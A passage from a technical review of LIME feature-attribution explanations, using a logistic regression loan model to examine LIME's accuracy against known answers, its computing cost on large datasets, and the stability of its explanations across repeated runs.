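Absolute sizes omit the sign, but an analyst can recover it by plotting each feature's attributions against its values. The exact attributions lie on a straight line whose slope is the model's coefficient. LIME's weights change in steps. From the lowest debts to the highest they are −0.32, −0.14, 0.06 and 0.40, and from the lowest incomes to the highest they are 0.25, 0.04, −0.07 and −0.22. The income weights show that higher income means lower risk, which an analyst couldn't tell from the applicant's 0.05 alone. Neither plot recovers the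 model's intercept, so an analyst who has only the attributions cannot calculate anyone's predicted probability.

Ribeiro and colleagues also use absolute weights. For texts, their global score for a word is the square root of its summed absolute weights over all explanations. Their procedure, SP-LIME, then uses these scores to choose a few varied instances to show the user. At each step, it adds the instance whose explanation contains the not-yet-covered words with the highest total score.

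Counting how often a feature ranks first is a cruder way to pool explanations. Dieber and Kirrane did this by hand for 50 rain forecasts. They report that afternoon humidity ranked first in all 50 explanations of their logistic regression. But their table also lists wind gusts first in 11 of the same 50, so at least one of the counts is wrong. Even a correct count would not show whether humidity raised or lowered the predicted chance of rain.

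### Tests against known answers

In the 2016 LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on the words. They limited these models to at most ten words for any one review, so the correct words were known. With 15,000 samples and ten words per explanation, LIME recovered more than 90% of the correct words for both kinds of model on both datasets.

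This result is good, but the test is easy because it checks only whether the right words appear somewhere in a list of ten. An explanation could give every word the wrong sign, rank the words in the wrong order, or fill the remaining places with irrelevant words, and still get a perfect score. Words are also the most favourable case for LIME on a logistic regression.

Rahnama and colleagues set a harder test in their study of 40 tables. They had LIME explain the log-odds and measured the rank correlation between the sizes of its weights and those of the model's own terms, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.885 for linear regression and only 0.258 for logistic regression. Since the log-odds are just as linear as the output of a linear regression, the type of model can't explain the gap. Splitting their results by the kind of data is more informative:

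| Model | Datasets | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 20 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression, numerical features only | 6 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression, some categorical features | 14 | 0.01 |

LIME ranks features about as well for logistic regression as for linear regression when all the features are numerical. With categorical features, its ranking is on average no better than chance.

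The benchmark probably causes part of this failure. Each category has its own 0/1 column, and because the benchmark does not measure from the mean, every category that a person doesn't belong to has a true score of zero, but LIME gives these absent categories weight. The benchmark is unlikely to explain all of the failure, because the Thera dataset has ten numerical features and only two categorical ones, and its correlation is still −0.16.

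*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* ran a related test on thousands of synthetic tasks and several real ones, using models whose additive structure determines the correct attributions. Every method tested, including LIME and SHAP, eventually gave features the wrong importance.

### Whether to explain a readable model at all

According to Rahnama and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2018 that local explanations such as LIME and SHAP can be inaccurate, and that nobody should rely on them for high-stakes decisions. The alternative is to use a model that people can read directly. This is plainly right for the loan applicant, because the exact figures take three multiplications and there is no reason to accept an approximation.

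Ribeiro and colleagues reply, in effect, that many linear models are readable only in principle. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can understand them all, even if every coefficient is visible. They add that very small linear models, with five to ten features, are unsuitable for text.

The argument for short explanations is strong, but it gives little reason to use LIME. Anyone who has the coefficients of a logistic regression on 10,000 words can calculate each word's exact attribution, sort the list and show the top ten. This list is as short as LIME's explanation and has no sampling error.

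The case for using LIME is much stronger when people can't interpret the model's features. In the wolf and husky study, for example, the features were unnamed outputs of a neural network, and LIME explained the predictions using patches of the photograph instead.

The students in that study first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Nearly half the students guessed from these photographs alone that the classifier might be using the snow, but they also guessed at other patterns. The explanations made them much more certain that it was the snow.

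Replacing the features with patches also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of patches can't explain the prediction.

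## What one explanation costs and why a large dataset is expensive

LIME explains the loan applicant's prediction in a fraction of a second. A lender with a million borrowers has to repeat the procedure for each of them, because every explanation needs its own surrogate. Knab and colleagues list efficiency as one of LIME's five main problems and trace it to the time LIME takes to generate samples, query the model and fit the surrogate.

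### Where the work goes in one explanation

The table breaks down the computation needed to explain one prediction with N samples and d features. The last two columns give rough counts of basic operations for N = 5,000, for the loan model and for a logistic regression with 100 features. K is the number of features in the final explanation, at most 10 by default.

| Step | Order of the work | Loan model | 100 features |
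|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the samples | N × d values | 15,000 | 500,000 |
| Query the model | N queries (d multiplications each) | 15,000 | 500,000 |
| Measure distances | N × d | 15,000 | 500,000 |
| Fit all features to select some | N × d² | 45,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Fit the selected features again | N × K² | 45,000 | 500,000 |

The loan model's column adds up to about 135,000 operations, which a modern processor finishes in well under a millisecond. Real runs take much longer, largely because random draws are slower than multiplications and each call to a Python library adds a fixed delay.

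The arithmetic needed to fit all d features grows with the square of d because regression compares every feature with every other. For a logistic regression, this fit takes about d times as much arithmetic as all 5,000 queries together. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) gives LIME's complexity as samples times features, which leaves out the second factor of d and the model's prediction time. Prediction time is negligible for a logistic regression but usually makes up the largest share of the total for bigger models.

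Feature selection can take more computation than the table shows. Forward selection, LIME's method for six features or fewer, tries every remaining feature at each step, so choosing six features out of 100 takes 585 small regressions. Choosing seven takes only the single fit in the table, so a seven-feature explanation may well be faster to compute.

The table doesn't include the number of training rows. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the time needed for an explanation depends on the number of samples and the time per query, not on the size of the dataset. The only exception is the initial pass over the training data to find the bin boundaries, means and frequencies. LIME makes this pass once, however many predictions it explains, and the package also accepts precomputed statistics.

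### Measured running times

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples, and about 10 minutes to explain a prediction of Inception, a neural network for images. Computers are faster now, but the inputs have also grown. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) lists computation among the main constraints on perturbation methods for microscope slides. RISE, a relative of LIME that covers random parts of the image, can need thousands of passes through the network for one slide.

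Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) report more recent timings for tabular data in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*. They used a 24-core processor to explain a forest of 100 trees that predicts reoffending. LIME took 0.028 seconds with 50 samples and 0.113 seconds with 500. Their timings closely fit a straight line, with a fixed time of about 0.02 seconds plus 0.2 milliseconds per sample, which suggests about one second for the default 5,000 samples. LIME should take less time to explain a logistic regression because it makes predictions faster than a forest, but this reduces only the time spent on queries.

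In *Shahin*, Hasani, Thirumuruganathan and colleagues (2021) found that queries to the model took 88% of LIME's running time when they explained a random forest on US census data. LIME took about 15.7 seconds per row on their machine, so it would still have taken almost 2 seconds if the forest had returned its predictions instantly. A logistic regression returns predictions almost instantly, so LIME's own sampling and fitting take up most of the time.

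A slow model has the opposite effect. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) reports that LIME took 14.6 seconds per row on A100 graphics processors with only 500 samples. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works for any model, took 53.7 seconds. It combined 64 samples with 32 background rows, which makes about 2,000 queries. Both its query count and its running time were roughly four times LIME's.

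Published comparisons differ on whether LIME or SHAP is faster, probably because SHAP is a family of methods. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* reports about 0.1 seconds per explanation for LIME and 30 seconds for SHAP. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), LIME was far slower than SHAP on a boosted-tree model, and the gap widened with more rows and more columns. TreeSHAP uses the structure of a tree model directly and avoids most of the queries, while KernelSHAP needs at least as many as LIME. Exact attribution for logistic regression also uses the model's structure directly, and it takes far less computation than TreeSHAP.

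### A million borrowers

Explaining m rows with N samples each takes m × N model predictions. For a million borrowers and the default 5,000 samples each, this is 5 billion predictions.

If each explanation takes 50 milliseconds, a plausible assumption for a small logistic regression, the whole job takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. The logistic regression itself would take only a few minutes of that. Running LIME ten times per borrower to see whether the explanations agree would take almost six days.

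The next table uses the times above to estimate how long it would take to explain a million rows on a single machine. The LendingClub figure is another measurement by Hasani and colleagues, for a random forest that predicts problem loans.

| What is explained | Time per row | One million rows |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 5,000 samples (assumed) | 0.05 s | 14 hours |
| Forest of 100 trees, 500 samples | 0.113 s | 31 hours |
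| Slow tabular model, 500 samples | 14.6 s | 169 days |
| Forest on LendingClub data, default settings | 17.5 s | 203 days |
| Logistic regression, exact attributions | 3 multiplications | under a second |

Exact attribution needs one multiplication per feature per row after subtracting the mean, or 3 million multiplications for all the borrowers in the loan model. A lender who has the coefficients can do this immediately in a spreadsheet, whereas LIME would take 14 hours and give a less accurate answer.

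Most of those 14 hours would be wasted, even for someone who specifically wanted LIME's explanations. With binning on, borrowers who share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. (The borrower's own row is also among the 5,000, but it changes the coefficients by less than 0.001.) Three features with four bins each allow just 64 combinations, so a million borrowers have at most 64 different explanations. Running LIME once per combination would take about 3 seconds. This saving disappears as the number of features grows, because ten features with four bins each allow more than a million combinations.

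TreeSHAP is designed for speed, but according to *Fast TreeSHAP*, it can still take up most of an industrial system's computing time when the data have millions of rows. The paper's two faster versions run 1.5 and 2.5 times as fast.

### Explaining only some of the rows

The easiest way to save time is to explain fewer rows. Explaining a random sample of 1,000 borrowers takes 50 seconds, and the sample is large enough for most summaries. For example, it estimates the average size of LIME's weight for debt, 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.004.

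The other 999,000 borrowers get no explanation, so sampling is no use to a lender who must give every rejected applicant a reason. The sample may also contain too few rare cases to study. If 1% of borrowers have been bankrupt, a sample of 1,000 will include only about ten of them.

SP-LIME picks a few varied instances to show the user, which reduces reading time but not computing time. It picks instances by the features in their explanations, so it has to explain every candidate row first. For a million candidates, that takes the full 14 hours, even if the user sees perhaps five explanations.

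SP-LIME chooses instances quickly by adding one at a time. Finding the best possible set is computationally hard, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that this method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible coverage. To reduce computation, the LIME package by default explains 1,000 randomly chosen rows and picks five of them. It explains the full dataset only if the user asks for it.

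Whether SP-LIME is worth the extra computing depends on the data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a text classifier that separated Christian from atheist posts partly by irrelevant words, such as those in email headers. In each round, online workers with no machine learning expertise saw explanations of ten posts and marked words to delete before the classifier was retrained. The classifier improved on new websites with both SP-LIME's picks and random picks, but it improved more with SP-LIME's. Workers who saw SP-LIME's picks removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 for random picks.

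SP-LIME is much less useful for the loan model. Every explanation contains all three features, so any one borrower covers them all and the remaining picks are arbitrary. Treating each range, such as "Debt > 0.67", as a separate feature would help, but four well-chosen borrowers would then cover all twelve ranges.

### Parallel machines and shared samples

Explanations of different rows do not depend on each other, so they are easy to divide among machines. Eight machines would finish the million borrowers in about 1.7 hours instead of 14. Dividing the work doesn't change the explanations or reduce the total computing, so the electricity and rental costs stay about the same.

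Batching, which means sending many inputs to the model at once, reduces the time per query. For tabular data, the LIME package passes all 5,000 samples to the prediction function in one call. Batching helps most with neural networks on graphics processors, which handle hundreds of inputs almost as quickly as one. Explaining several instances in one batch is harder. The documentation of Captum, an explanation library for neural networks, recommends giving LIME one example at a time because each needs a separate surrogate.

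Hasani and colleagues' system, Shahin, reduces the total work by reusing samples. It works in three steps:

1. Shahin looks for combinations of values that many rows in the batch share, for example debt in the top quarter together with income in the second.
2. For each common combination, it generates 100 samples that have those values, draws the other features as usual, and stores the model's predictions.
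3. When it explains a row that contains the combination, it reuses the stored samples and predictions, and generates only as many new ones as it still needs.

Hasani and colleagues report that on the census data this made LIME 10.8 times as fast for 1,000 rows and 20.8 times as fast for 50,000. The average times they list for 1,000 rows, 15.67 seconds per row before and 1.84 after, imply that it was only 8.5 times as fast. For the LendingClub loans, the time fell from 17.5 seconds to 1.7. With 1,000 rows or more, Shahin on one machine was faster than ordinary LIME on eight machines.

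Shahin's 20.8-fold speedup is close to the most one could expect. Drawing samples and querying the model took a little over 95% of LIME's time, and removing 95% of the work makes a program 20 times as fast. Shahin would help less with a logistic regression, where the queries it avoids take little time. It also helps less when rows arrive one at a time, as loan applications do, because it can't look for common combinations in advance. In that setting it was about three to four times as fast as LIME after 1,000 rows.

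Shahin's weights differed from LIME's by up to 0.1, though the features kept the same ranking. Hasani and colleagues call the difference small and compare it to the effect of changing LIME's random seed. But 0.1 is twice the loan applicant's weight for income, so it is small only compared with a large weight like the 0.40 for debt. Hasani and colleagues attribute the difference to a randomised method for solving the ridge regression. The samples may also contribute, because stored samples match the row on the common values more often than LIME's own draws would.

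LIME's default sampler ignores the instance, so a much simpler way to share samples is to use the same 4,999 random rows for every borrower. The model would run once for each shared row and once for each borrower, which makes about a million queries instead of 5 billion. LIME would still have to compare the bins, calculate the weights and fit a surrogate for each borrower.

Explanations that share the same sampled rows also share the same sampling error. If those rows happen to overstate the effect of debt, they overstate it for every borrower in similar bins. With separate samples, such errors largely cancel when an analyst averages over many borrowers.

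### When every query is expensive

Unlike with logistic regression, almost all the computation in explaining a language model goes into querying it. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, counted the operations for BERT, a fairly small language model by current standards. One pass over a sentence of about 30 words takes 2.72 billion operations, and LIME with 4,096 samples takes 11,147 billion. The same number of queries to a logistic regression on 30 words would take about 120,000 multiplications.

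PLEX avoids the samples by training a second, much smaller neural network to predict the explanation. BERT represents each word, and the sentence as a whole, as a list of 768 numbers. The small network transforms these lists, and a word's score is the similarity between its transformed list and the sentence's. The network learns to match the scores that LIME or SHAP gave the words in several hundred or a few thousand sentences. After that, explaining a new sentence takes one pass through BERT and a little extra computation.

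| Sentence | LIME samples | Operations, LIME (billions) | Operations, PLEX (billions) | Time, LIME | Time, PLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 words | 256 | 261 | 1.02 | 5.67 s | 0.52 s |
| About 20 words | 1,024 | 1,917 | 1.87 | 7.13 s | 0.54 s |
| About 30 words | 4,096 | 11,147 | 2.72 | 40.77 s | 0.55 s |
| About 30 words | 8,192 | 22,294 | 2.72 | 113 s | 0.55 s |

The number of operations falls by a factor almost exactly equal to the number of samples, because one pass replaces thousands. The running time falls by a smaller factor, between 11 and 205, partly because BERT processes LIME's samples in batches. For a fixed number of samples, LIME's operations grow roughly in proportion to the length of the sentence. Rahulamathavan and colleagues say that LIME's computation grows exponentially with length, but their figures don't show this, and they used more samples for longer sentences.

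Before it can explain anything, PLEX needs about an hour to produce LIME's scores and six hours of training for each classification task. At 4,096 samples per explanation, PLEX takes less total time than LIME after about 630 long sentences. For a million such sentences, LIME would take more than 15 months and PLEX about a week.

The hour taken to compute LIME's scores looks surprisingly short. For tweet emotion recognition, that is 1.5 seconds for each of 2,400 sentences, about a quarter of the shortest LIME time in the table. Either this step ran on a faster set-up, or LIME used very few samples, in which case PLEX learned from noisy explanations.

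PLEX is faster than LIME but considerably less accurate. On the emotion task, the two methods agreed on the most important word about 80% of the time, but their lists of the top three words overlapped by only about 50%. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, because deleting the words that PLEX ranked highest lowered BERT's accuracy about as much as deleting LIME's. Still, a network trained on LIME's output will probably also learn LIME's systematic errors, and a new version of the classifier would normally need a new explainer.

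Another way to reduce the number of queries is to choose the samples more carefully. Chugh and colleagues propose EAGLE, which repeatedly generates 1,000 candidate samples and queries the model only on the ten likely to be most informative about the surrogate's coefficients. It needed 22% to 38% fewer queries than BayesLIME, a related method, to reduce the uncertainty in the coefficients by the same amount. But choosing the samples made it slower than ordinary LIME. With 500 samples, EAGLE took 8.16 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.113 seconds for LIME. The extra time would make little sense for a logistic regression, but it could be worthwhile for a model with a fee for every query.

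Commercial language models charge for every query and usually don't reveal the internal representations that PLEX needs. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) calls standard methods prohibitively expensive for models such as GPT-4o and proposes explaining a cheaper model instead. The explanation describes the cheaper model, so it is useful only if both models rely on the same words. Checking this requires querying the expensive model, but far less often than using it to explain every input.

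## How much an explanation changes when LIME is run again

LIME draws new random samples every time it runs, so two explanations of the same applicant and the same model usually differ a little. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) identifies three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random draws, the choice of settings (such as the number of samples and how far they spread from the instance), and variation between instances, since LIME may give a sensible explanation for one document and a meaningless one for the next. Only the random draws can change an explanation when the model, instance and settings stay the same. For a logistic regression, we can calculate how large that change will be.

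### The standard error of a coefficient

With default settings, LIME's coefficient for the loan applicant's debt approaches 0.40 as the number of samples grows. The coefficient from any single run differs from this limit by a random amount, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference.

Suppose each feature has four equally likely bins and the kernel is so wide that all N samples have the same weight. Let eᵢ be the residual for sample i, the gap between the model's probability and the prediction of the best possible surrogate. Least squares treats the binary features nearly separately, so the error in the coefficient of feature j is

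β̂ⱼ − βⱼ = Σ (zᵢⱼ − z̄ⱼ) eᵢ / Σ (zᵢⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²

If the residuals have a standard deviation of s, the variance of this error is s² divided by the sum in the denominator. A binary feature that equals 1 in a quarter of the samples has a variance of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so the sum is about 3N/16. Taking the square root gives

standard error = s × √(16/(3N)) = s × √(5.33/N)

For the applicant, s is about 0.18. With 5,000 samples, the standard error is 0.18 × 0.033, or about 0.006, and the default kernel width gives almost the same figure. The error is about the same for all three features, so it is negligible next to debt's coefficient of 0.40, noticeable next to income's 0.05, and about as large as the 0.007 for open accounts.

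| Samples | Standard error | Runs where open accounts has the wrong sign | Runs where open accounts outranks income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | 43% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 30% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 12% | almost none |
| 20,000 | 0.003 | 1% | almost none |

Debt comes first in almost every run, even with 100 samples. The order of the weakest features varies much more between runs. If the lender's table also contained age and the model ignored it, LIME would rank age above open accounts in about a third of runs with 5,000 samples.

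Because N is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. The 5.33 depends on how often the binary feature equals 1. With deciles, the feature equals 1 in only a tenth of the samples, and 5.33 becomes 11.1. For a category that includes one borrower in 100, it becomes 101, which raises the standard error to about 0.026.

### Why binning causes most of the noise

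The residuals come mostly from binning, because samples with the same zeros and ones can have quite different probabilities. The coefficients therefore depend partly on how many high debts a run happens to draw within a bin.

Turning binning off removes nearly all of this variation. The table shows the result for open accounts, the applicant's weakest feature, with 5,000 samples and the default kernel width.

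| What LIME explains | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, without bins | 0.1 | practically 0 |
| Probability, without bins | 0.02 | about 0.0005 |
| Log-odds, with quartile bins | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Probability, with quartile bins (the default) | 0.007 | 0.006 |

When LIME explains the log-odds without binning the features, every residual is zero, and the ridge penalty makes runs differ only at around the fifth decimal place. For unbinned probabilities, the residuals are small because a straight line follows the sigmoid closely in this region. Switching from probabilities to log-odds while keeping the bins doesn't reduce the relative error, because the coefficient and its error grow by about the same factor.

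### A guarantee that asks for too many samples

Theorem 1 of *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, which gives the limits of the binned coefficients, also states how many samples are enough to get close to them. Let d be the number of features, q the number of bins per feature, ν the kernel width and C the largest absolute output of the model. The constant c is the average factor by which one feature reduces a sample's weight, 0.81 for the applicant. With probability at least 1 − η, the coefficients (including the intercept) are within a total distance ε of their limits if N is at least the larger of

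2¹² C d⁴ q⁴ exp(1/ν²) log(8d/η) / (c²ᵈ ε²)

and

2¹⁵ C² d⁷ q⁸ exp(2/ν²) log(8d/η) / (c⁴ᵈ ε²)

For the applicant, the second expression is larger. With an allowed error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, it comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ samples. At 50 milliseconds per 5,000 samples, LIME would take about 39,000 years. The standard errors above, however, suggest that roughly 150 samples would be enough.

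The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every bounded model and its proof combines several worst cases. It has the right dependence on accuracy, since halving ε multiplies N by four, and it proves that the coefficients converge as N grows. But it is too loose to use for choosing a sample size. The paper's only practical advice is to take N as large as possible, and it warns that convergence is poor at small kernel widths.

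### Measures of agreement between runs

Most studies of run-to-run stability compare the lists of features that LIME returns. The Jaccard index divides the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Suppose one run lists debt, income and open accounts, and another lists debt, income and age. The lists share two of four features, so the Jaccard index is 2/4 = 0.5.

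*Statistical stability indices for LIME* proposes two measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the number of features two runs share divided by the length of one list, averaged over all pairs of runs. For the pair above, the VSI is 2/3, or 67. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) uses a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient. It is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals for a feature overlap, averaged over the features.

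All three measures can miss an obvious disagreement. Consider two runs on the loan model, where each interval extends about 0.012 to either side of the coefficient:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Do the intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.404 | 0.397 | Yes |
| Income | 0.052 | 0.041 | Yes |
| Open accounts | −0.002 | 0.011 | Yes |

Both runs list all three features, so the Jaccard index is 1 and the VSI is 100. All the intervals overlap, so the CSI is also 100. Yet a reader would think from the first run that the applicant's number of accounts slightly lowered the risk, and from the second that it raised it.

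Another weakness of the CSI is that it barely depends on the number of samples when the intervals are correct. Two such intervals fail to overlap only if the coefficients are about 3.9 standard errors apart, which happens by chance in roughly 0.6% of pairs. The CSI is then about 99 with either 100 or 5,000 samples, because using fewer samples makes the coefficients noisier but also widens the intervals. A low CSI mainly means that the interval formula has failed, for example because the kernel is too narrow. This fits the paper's own demonstration, in which ten runs explained one prediction of a boosted-tree model trained on Italian loans. The runs agreed well with each other under one choice of kernel width and penalty, and badly under another.

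A newer paper, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), proposes scoring how well the distributions of different features' attributions separate over repeated runs. This is closer to what a reader needs to know. For the applicant, the distribution for debt is far from those for open accounts and an unused feature, which would overlap heavily with each other. The scores for LIME depended little on the number of runs, so a user doesn't need hundreds of runs.

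### How unstable LIME is on other models

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured LIME's stability on two models much more complicated than a logistic regression. One was a random forest of 500 trees that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements. The other was a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements taken in each of 24 hours, or 600 features in total. They ran LIME 20 times on each of 50 cases per model, with 1,000 samples per run, and calculated the average Jaccard index of the top features. They did the same for their own method, S-LIME, which adds samples until the choice of features is stable.

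| Features compared | Forest: LIME | Forest: S-LIME | Network: LIME | Network: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

LIME was fairly stable for the forest and very unstable for the network. An index of 0.34 for five features means that two runs typically shared only two or three. These 2021 results probably overstate the instability under LIME's default settings, because Zhou and colleagues used a fifth of the default number of samples and selected features with Lasso, an optional setting in the package.

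The average can also obscure how simple some disagreements are. For one tumour, the index was 0.61 for the top feature and 1 for the top two. These values would result if the same two features always took the first two places, with one first in 15 of 20 runs and the other first in the remaining five. In that case, the explanation is more stable than 0.61 suggests, because only the order of the two features changes.

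An example in the paper's appendix shows that the problem can occur even with a simple model. The model is the function x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with independent, normally distributed features and no noise. With 1,000 samples, Lasso added x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs. Ordinary least squares would have recovered all three coefficients exactly from any of those samples.

Lasso adds features one at a time. When it chooses between x₂ and x₃, it compares how strongly each covaries with the part of the output not yet explained. The true gap between these covariances is 0.05, but with 1,000 samples the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.057, because the unexplained effects of all three features act as noise. The estimated gap will therefore often have the wrong sign.

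LIME's explanation can also change between runs when it explains the log-odds of a logistic regression without bins. The fit with all features is exact in every run, but if the user requests only the top two, both the features LIME selects and the coefficients it reports depend on the random draws. Turning feature selection off avoids this.

Text explanations vary too. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, compared an explanation based on 5,000 samples with others based on 1,000 to 10,000 samples, under two random seeds. They scored similarity from 0% to 100%, giving most weight to the highest-ranked words. Average similarity was between 80% and 82% for three combinations of model and dataset, and 67% for BERT on film reviews. These averages are only rough because they tested one arbitrarily chosen document per combination. They consider 5,000 samples suitable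 for short and medium-length texts, but point out that this default has no formal justification.

### More samples, and when to stop

The simplest way to make an explanation more stable is to draw more samples. For a small logistic regression, 20,000 samples take perhaps a fifth of a second and halve the error at the default sample size. If the model is slow or expensive to query, the extra samples add a lot of time or money. A user also doesn't know in advance how many samples are enough.

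S-LIME answers that question with a statistical test at each step of feature selection:

1. Draw an initial set of samples, for example 1,000, and query the model.
2. Find the two remaining features that vary most closely with the unexplained part of the output.
3. Estimate the probability that a fresh set of samples would put them in the same order.
4. If the probability is high enough, add the leading feature and return to step 2. Otherwise, calculate how many samples are needed, draw them and start the selection again.

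Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the average products of each feature with the unexplained output. The test accepts the order if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z × √(2V/n)

where V is the variance of the difference between the two products for a single sample, n is the number of samples, and Z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The factor of 2 is there because the old run and the new one are both noisy. If the gap falls short, S-LIME multiplies n by the square of the ratio between the required and the observed number of standard errors. For example, if the gap is 0.8 of the square root after 1,000 samples, the next attempt uses 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or about 4,200. The example with coefficients of 0.75 and 0.7 would need about 7,000.

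The test may never end if two features are equally important, so S-LIME needs a cap on the number of samples. Zhou and colleagues set it at 10,000 for the tumour forest and 100,000 for the sepsis network. A lender who asks for five features from a model that uses only three will usually reach the cap, because the last two places go to features with no effect, which no number of samples can put in order. S-LIME also tests only the two leading candidates at each step, so the confidence level doesn't cover the whole list.

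### Intervals around the coefficients

BayesLIME reports how large the noise is rather than removing it. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) give the surrogate's coefficients a probability distribution, starting from a vague prior and updating it with the model's outputs. The resulting distribution is centred on LIME's ridge solution, and its spread gives a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability. For the applicant, the intervals would be about 0.40 ± 0.01 for debt and 0.007 ± 0.01 for open accounts. The second interval includes zero, so the sign of that coefficient is too uncertain to interpret.

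The intervals were accurate in tests on four datasets: two tabular, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. Between 91% and 97% of the time, a 95% interval based on only 100 samples contained the value that LIME gave with 10,000 samples.

BayesLIME can also estimate the cost of a desired precision. After a small initial run, the total number of samples needed is

N = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/z)²)

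Here s² is the weighted average of the squared residuals, π̄ is the average weight, W is the distance from the centre of the interval to its edge, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This is the standard-error formula above solved for N, except that it has 4 in place of 5.33 because it assumes that each binary feature equals 1 in half the samples. It therefore underestimates the number of samples needed for a table with quartile bins. To get the applicant's coefficients to within 0.01, it gives about 5,000 samples, while the correct number is about 6,600.

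The intervals are less reliable with a narrow kernel. BayesLIME assumes that the variance of the residuals is inversely proportional to the weights. For the applicant at a kernel width of 0.5, the weights differ by a factor of 400 but the residual variances differ by far less, so the interval is roughly half as wide as it should be. At the default kernel width, it is only about 8% too narrow.

As the number of samples grows, the intervals shrink to zero width around the value LIME converges to. Slack and colleagues prove this and add that a separate error term converges to the surrogate's bias. A very narrow interval for the applicant's income would thus be centred on 0.05 and would not show the reader that the model's coefficient is −0.8.

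### Drawing samples from the kernel

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace much of LIME's instability on images to tiny sample weights. If LIME samples everywhere and then gives most samples a weight near zero, it queries the model thousands of times but uses the information from only a few of those queries. The ridge penalty then dominates the fit, as it does for the loan applicant when the kernel is very narrow.

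GLIME draws each sample with a probability proportional to the weight LIME's kernel would have given it, then counts all samples equally. With unlimited samples the two methods give the same coefficients, but GLIME wastes fewer queries. Tan and colleagues explained an image classifier's predictions for 100 photographs with ten random seeds each. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400.

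They also prove that a number of samples proportional to d⁵ exp(4/σ²) is enough for GLIME, where σ is the kernel width, compared with d⁹ 2⁸ᵈ exp(8/σ²) for LIME. They conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples. The bounds alone don't prove this, because each gives only a number that is enough, and Theorem 1 shows how far such a number can be from the number needed. The experiments are better evidence that LIME needs more samples than GLIME.

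Tan and colleagues' diagnosis depends on how LIME measures distance. With the formula they analyse, an image with 10 of its 20 patches missing gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With cosine distance, which LIME's text code uses, the same image gets a weight of about 0.5 at the same kernel width.

For the loan applicant at the default kernel width, GLIME would draw the applicant's own bin with probability 0.31 instead of 0.25, which would lower the standard error by less than 10%. GLIME would help more with narrow kernels. At a width of 0.5, it would roughly halve the standard error, and at 0.3 it would keep 98% of each coefficient, compared with 48% under LIME's penalty.

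### Using training rows instead of random draws

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, developed for medical diagnosis, does without random draws:

1. Group the training rows into clusters, by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups.
2. Find the training row closest to the instance, and take the cluster it belongs to.
3. Fit a linear model to the rows in that cluster.

None of DLIME's steps involves chance, so the same instance always gets the same explanation. Zafar and Khan compared ten runs of DLIME and LIME for one randomly chosen patient from each of three medical datasets. DLIME's average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) was zero, while LIME's was between 9% and 18% for random forests and between 39% and 58% for neural networks.

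DLIME removes the variation between runs, but not the error from having a finite sample. If the applicant's cluster contained 300 borrowers and DLIME used LIME's bins, the coefficients would have a standard error of about 0.024, the same as LIME's with 300 samples, but the error would be identical in every run. This error may be large for small datasets. The hepatitis data, for example, had only 80 usable patients and 20 features, and DLIME split the training rows into two clusters. With two clusters, the neighbourhood can also contain much of the dataset, so the explanation may not be very local.

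Using real rows keeps the correlations that LIME's sampler loses, but it makes the effects of features such as loan size and monthly payment harder to separate.

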